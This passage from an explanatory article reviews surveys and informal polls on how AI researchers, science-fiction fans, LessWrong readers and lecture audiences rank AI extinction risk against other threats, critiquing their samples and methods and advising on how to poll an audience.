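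Headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity leave out that the researchers' estimate also covered disempowerment. Grace accepts that the researchers may have put only a small part of that 5% on literal extinction.

O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people for the London survey. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started it. Grace puts the rate at 4%, which matches the 4,260 responses analysed (4.3%). About 15% of those invited took AI Impacts' survey, which also offered payment. Neither survey's response rate is high, so both may miss the views of researchers who ignore such emails.

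#### Different kinds of researcher

A smaller study suggests that survey results depend on which AI researchers take part. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated. At least 20% must have agreed with both statements, and they may think the danger is real but exaggerated.

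Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether the risks were overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The averages are rough because there were only about ten safety researchers and 18 people from industry, but the gap between safety researchers and the others is large. A survey's "AI experts" would be much more worried if it recruited mainly through safety organisations than if it recruited through software companies.

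#### Why the researchers' surveys don't rank the threats

Neither large survey shows whether AI researchers fear AI more than nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, because both asked only about AI. The London team wanted to compare researchers' hopes and worries about AI with the public's, and AI Impacts wanted forecasts of AI's progress and effects, so neither needed to ask about other dangers.

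AI Impacts asked researchers about priorities, but only within the field. One question concerned the problem that an advanced AI might do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. More than half of researchers called this very important or one of the most important problems in AI, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. In another question, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had at the time, but they could want the same for pandemic research, so this doesn't show how they would rank the two.

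A researcher who gives AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or similar disempowerment might put nuclear war at 1% or at 20%, so the answer doesn't show how they rank the two threats. AI Impacts could learn the ranking by asking how likely each threat is to cause that outcome within the same period.

Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of language-technology researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The question compared how bad the two disasters might be, not how likely they are.

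A 2022 study asked specialists in different dangers about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median expert on nuclear or biological risks put it at 2%. The difference could easily be due to chance, because there were only 59 experts across these fields. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median of 0.38%.

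These surveys of researchers date from 2022 to 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon".

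## Science-fiction audiences and informal polls

Science-fiction fans have encountered dangerous machines in dozens of films and novels, which could make them more afraid of AI than other people or make the idea seem like entertainment. Nobody appears to have asked a large group of fans to rank AI against nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, so the evidence about them is indirect. The informal polls that compare these threats come from other audiences, such as the readers of a website and the guests at a conference on catastrophes.

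### What fans worry about

Geek Native, a geek-culture website, once gave away a novel from the *Halo* video-game series. To enter, readers had to say whether they were geeks and whether AI would become a danger to humanity in their lifetime. About 41% said it would. The share was 43% among the geeks and 38% among the others.

The site doesn't give the number of entrants, but the smallest total that fits its percentages is 162, including 99 geeks. In a sample that size, the gap between geeks and others could easily be due to chance. Nearly four in ten entrants said they weren't geeks, so some had probably come for the prize. The question didn't define "danger" or mention any other threat.

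*A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023) asked 121 people about science fiction and AI in January and February 2023. The researchers first advertised in Reddit forums about the two subjects, but few people replied, so they turned to mailing lists, social media and their own contacts. At least 41 respondents had doctorates, so the sample probably reflects the researchers' circles as much as it does science-fiction fans.

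Most respondents (59%) expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives, while 27% expected a negative one. The more pessimistic comments the researchers highlight are about corporate greed, inequality and people losing the habit of thinking for themselves, not machines taking over.

Of 121 respondents, 113 said science fiction had influenced their view of AI at least slightly, though only 16 called the influence extreme. People may not know what shaped their opinions. The researchers didn't check whether respondents who reported more influence were more pessimistic, and they didn't ask about threats other than AI.

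Arguments about AI at the 2025 World Science Fiction Convention (Worldcon) were mostly about work and honesty. GeekWire (2025) reported that the organisers had used ChatGPT to vet possible panellists, then apologised after an outcry and repeated the process without AI. Some writers and fans set up a one-day rival convention free of AI. Frank Catalano, who spoke on three panels, called AI "an existential issue" for writers, meaning it might make their work obsolete.

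Speakers on one panel worried about fake pictures that many people can't recognise as fake, and about governments or owners making chatbots favour their politics. One speaker, the writer Ramez Naam, expected AI to make people generally richer. None of the remarks GeekWire quotes concern extinction, but the panel was about AI's effect on society, and a few speakers' views don't show what the fans in the audience thought.

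No show-of-hands poll comparing AI with other threats at a science-fiction convention appears to be on record.

### Does fiction make people more afraid?

Films could raise AI's place in the rankings by giving people a vivid picture of an AI disaster, which would come to mind easily and so seem more likely, as support theory would predict. But films could also lower AI's place by teaching people to see the danger as fantasy, like zombies and alien invasions. Carpenter, in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, suggests that the silliness of science-fiction metaphors can soften an ugly policy argument and make people laugh.

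The most direct test concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* describes a YouGov survey in which 55% of 1,000 Americans opposed such weapons and 53% supported a campaign to ban them. Campaigners call the weapons "killer robots", and critics of the campaigners accuse them of frightening the public with images from films.

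The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested that accusation and summarised the results on the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a set of hit films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons and half afterwards. If a reminder of the films changes opinions, the two halves should differ. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" affected opinions.

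Neither the reminder nor the name had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Only the people who had seen the most science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if the film questions came first.

In their summary, Young and Carpenter call the effect among fans strong but give no figures for it. The full sample had about 500 people in each half, so a difference of less than about 6 points could have gone undetected. The result for fans depends on far fewer people. If fans made up a fifth of the sample, each half would contain about 100 of them, and a difference of up to about 14 points could be due to chance.

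The study also can't show that films turned the fans against the weapons, because the researchers didn't decide which films the fans had watched. People who already distrust machines may enjoy films in which machines go wrong. The researchers controlled only the order of the questions, so the safest reading is that a reminder of the films strengthened an opinion many fans already held.

Carpenter's finding about the name is more solid. Support for the ban campaign stayed the same whether the question used its name, the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", or a neutral description. Zhang and Dafoe's test of "AI" against "robots" found no clear difference either. So the word "robots" in YouGov's label may distort answers less than it seems to, though none of these studies asked about extinction.

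Arguments may influence public opinion more than names do. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes research in which support for autonomous weapons rose when the question presented them as more necessary.

When Young and Carpenter let people explain their fears in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. In Santos and colleagues' survey, 93% said it had influenced them when the question suggested it. The samples are very different, but the gap resembles the one between people's answers to open questions about threats and their answers to questions that list the threats.

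Santos and colleagues also cite a nationwide survey by Nader and colleagues, with 1,222 responses, that found a link between people's beliefs about AI in entertainment and their beliefs about real AI. Again, it's hard to tell which influences the other. Appel and co-authors avoided this problem by choosing which film people watched. People who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role understood such robots more clearly afterwards than people who watched a control film. This supports the idea that films make machines easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that films make people more afraid, since a familiar robot might be less frightening than a strange one.

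The evidence that fiction makes people dismiss the danger is even weaker. In Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey, only 2.9% of those who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement called the idea science fiction. Others may have thought the same but given a more respectable reason.

A better experiment would randomly assign people different stories and then ask everyone to rank the threats. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used a suitable design to study support for science funding. It randomly assigned 1,007 adults to one of three groups. One group spent about six minutes co-writing a personalised story about delayed medical care, another read a ready-made story about a girl whose cancer treatment worked, and the third did an interactive placebo task. A study of AI could have one group read about a machine takeover, another about a nuclear war and a third about something harmless. If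 the takeover story raised AI's rank more than the nuclear story raised that of nuclear war, fiction would have a special effect on fear of AI.

### Informal polls that compare threats

#### LessWrong's readers

LessWrong is a discussion site whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone. In its surveys, readers chose from a list the one disaster they thought most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100.

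| Disaster | 2011 (1,090 people) | 2012 (1,195 people) | 2014 (1,503 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 17.8% | 23% | 20.6% |
| Unfriendly AI | 16.5% | 13.5% | 16.2% |
| Nuclear war | 13.9% | 13.1% | 15.8% |
| Environmental collapse | 13.3% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Economic or political collapse | 12.3% | 11.6% | 10% |
| Natural pandemic | 8.2% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| Nanotechnology | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
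| Asteroid | 4.2% | 3.6% | 4.3% |

*2011 Survey Results* lists environmental collapse at 12.3%, but its 145 votes out of 1,090 come to 13.3%. A commenter on the site later mistakenly quoted 14.5% as AI's share in 2012, which is the figure for environmental collapse.

LessWrong readers chose AI far more often than the public does. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, Americans chose nuclear war about ten times as often as AI, whereas LessWrong readers chose AI slightly more often than nuclear war in every survey. Although the site is known for its warnings about AI, more than four in five of these readers chose something else. An engineered pandemic was always the top choice, and the two kinds of pandemic on the list together received 26–31% of responses.

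The time limit probably lowered AI's ranking. In the 2011 survey, the median guess for the date of the singularity, roughly the point when AI surpasses human intelligence, was 2080, and a quarter of the guesses were 2150 or later. People who didn't expect such an AI this century had little reason to choose it. By 2022 the median guess was about 2043, according to *2022 Survey Results*, so AI might rank higher on the site today.

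More involved readers were more likely to choose AI. One reader analysed the answers of 822 people in 2011, combining their time on the site, their score from other users' votes and how many of Yudkowsky's essays they had read to measure involvement. The site may have persuaded them, or people who already agreed with it may have stayed longer. Working with computers seems to have mattered much less. In 2012, 14.4% of readers in computing chose AI, compared with 13.5% of all readers.

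In 2012, 22% of these people had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Since the site was also full of essays arguing about AI, the survey can't separate the effect of the stories from that of the essays.

In later LessWrong surveys, readers' average estimate of the chance that humanity would reach 2100 without such a disaster fell from 72% in 2014 to 59% in 2022. But only 186 people answered in 2022, and about a quarter of them said they had taken an earlier LessWrong survey. The fall could mean that readers had become more worried or just that different readers answered. The question was also easy to misread, because it was titled "Global Catastrophic Risk" but asked for the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

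#### Two polls in Oxford

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, handed out an informal questionnaire at an Oxford conference on such risks. Participants guessed the chance of various disasters before 2100 at three levels of severity. These are the median answers for five of them:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
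| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |

AI ranks last of the five as a cause of a disaster that kills a million people, but ties for first as a cause of extinction. The participants apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, but that a nuclear war on that scale would usually leave survivors. No other poll shows as clearly how much AI's rank can depend on whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction. The guesses themselves deserve less weight because they came from conference attendees who filled in the form.

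The conference's median guess for the chance of extinction from all causes was 19%. TORCH's *The Noise That Keeps Me Awake*, a page from an Oxford humanities centre, states that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours "calculated" a 19% chance of extinction by 2100. That figure is almost certainly the median guess from the 2008 questionnaire, not the result of a calculation.

The same page describes a stall at Oxford's Science and Ideas Festival, where visitors put stickers on a poster of eight worries to show what they spent most time worrying about. Four were threats to humanity: climate disaster, war, an engineered pandemic and superintelligent AI. The others were money, politics, health and identity. Red stickers meant serious worry and yellow meant milder worry, and visitors could write their age on them.

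The organisers suspected that personal troubles leave people with less attention for threats to humanity. A similar idea is that more pressing concerns keep AI off people's lists of political priorities. TORCH gives no sticker counts, so how AI ranked on the poster is unknown.

Even sticker counts would only partly test the idea that money worries crowd out worries about AI. More stickers on money than on AI would show that people spend more time worrying about money, but not that they worry less about AI as a result. The organisers would need to know which stickers came from the same person, so they could check whether people with many personal worries marked fewer threats to humanity. Visitors could also see where earlier visitors had put their stickers, which may have influenced them.

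### A lecture at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Soares talked for 13 minutes, and then the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

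Before Soares's talk, 93% of the respondents agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, 23 points more than the 70% of American voters who agreed in 2023. After the talk, 96% of the respondents agreed.

Some of the 23 points may come from changes in opinion since 2023, and agreement could not rise much from 93%. The event did raise the share who strongly agreed from 73% to 85%. But people's choice to attend probably explains much more of the high figure than anything they heard there.

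The audience also estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change. People chose from bands, most of them 15 or 20 points wide, so the median could only move from the middle of one band to the middle of the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

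Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, of whom nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it, but that is too few people to show a trend. Before the event, people who knew more about the subject hadn't given clearly higher or lower estimates than those who knew less. The book's title may have attracted people who were already worried, whether or not they knew the arguments.

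The before-and-after design is a strength, because each person's second answer can be compared with their first. But there was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker also helped write the study. Nobody polled the audience again, so the change may have faded within days.

The 93% figure also leaves out about half the audience. Of roughly 180 people who came, 129 answered beforehand, 113 answered afterwards and 89 did both. The figure represents 83 of those 89 people, or 46% of everyone present. The published results don't show whether the rest of the audience felt the same way.

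### What an audience poll can show, and how to run one

An informal poll can show that a view exists in a group. In 2011, 180 LessWrong readers thought AI was the disaster most likely to kill most of humanity this century, which is worth knowing even if they were not representative of any wider group. A poll can also show that a group's views have changed, if the same people answer twice. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) recommends the survey partly as a way to see who uses the site, which is a sensible aim.

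Like other convenience samples, these polls can't show how the public ranks the threats. Weighting by age and sex wouldn't fix this, because the interests that bring people to a site or a lecture are closely tied to what they think about AI.

Someone polling a convention could still learn much more from a written survey than from a show of hands. Before any speaker mentions AI, people would write down the three things they think most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, as in Elsey and Moss's British survey. They would then turn the sheet over and choose up to three threats from a list, which should include "none of these" and "don't know". Using the same wording as a national poll would let the pollster see how unusual the audience is.

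Printing the list in two orders also helps, because the organiser can then check whether position matters. In 2011, LessWrong's organiser worried that one question's mention of 2100 might influence guesses about the singularity, changed the question order after 104 responses, and found no significant difference. An absurd question can help to catch people who answer as a joke. The 2022 survey asked for the chance that shape-shifting reptiles control the world, and no answer was higher than 7%.

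The organiser should count the people in the room as well as the sheets. Suppose that 200 people attend, 100 hand in a sheet and 60 of those name AI. AI gets 60% of the sheets, but its share of the whole room could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, depending on how the other 100 people would have answered. A show of hands makes non-response harder to count, because people who keep their hands down could disagree, be undecided or not be listening. People can also look at their neighbours before they vote.

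If the event includes a talk about AI, people can answer the same questions again at the end, with a code on each sheet to match their two sets of answers. Asking them again a month later would show whether any change in their views had lasted.
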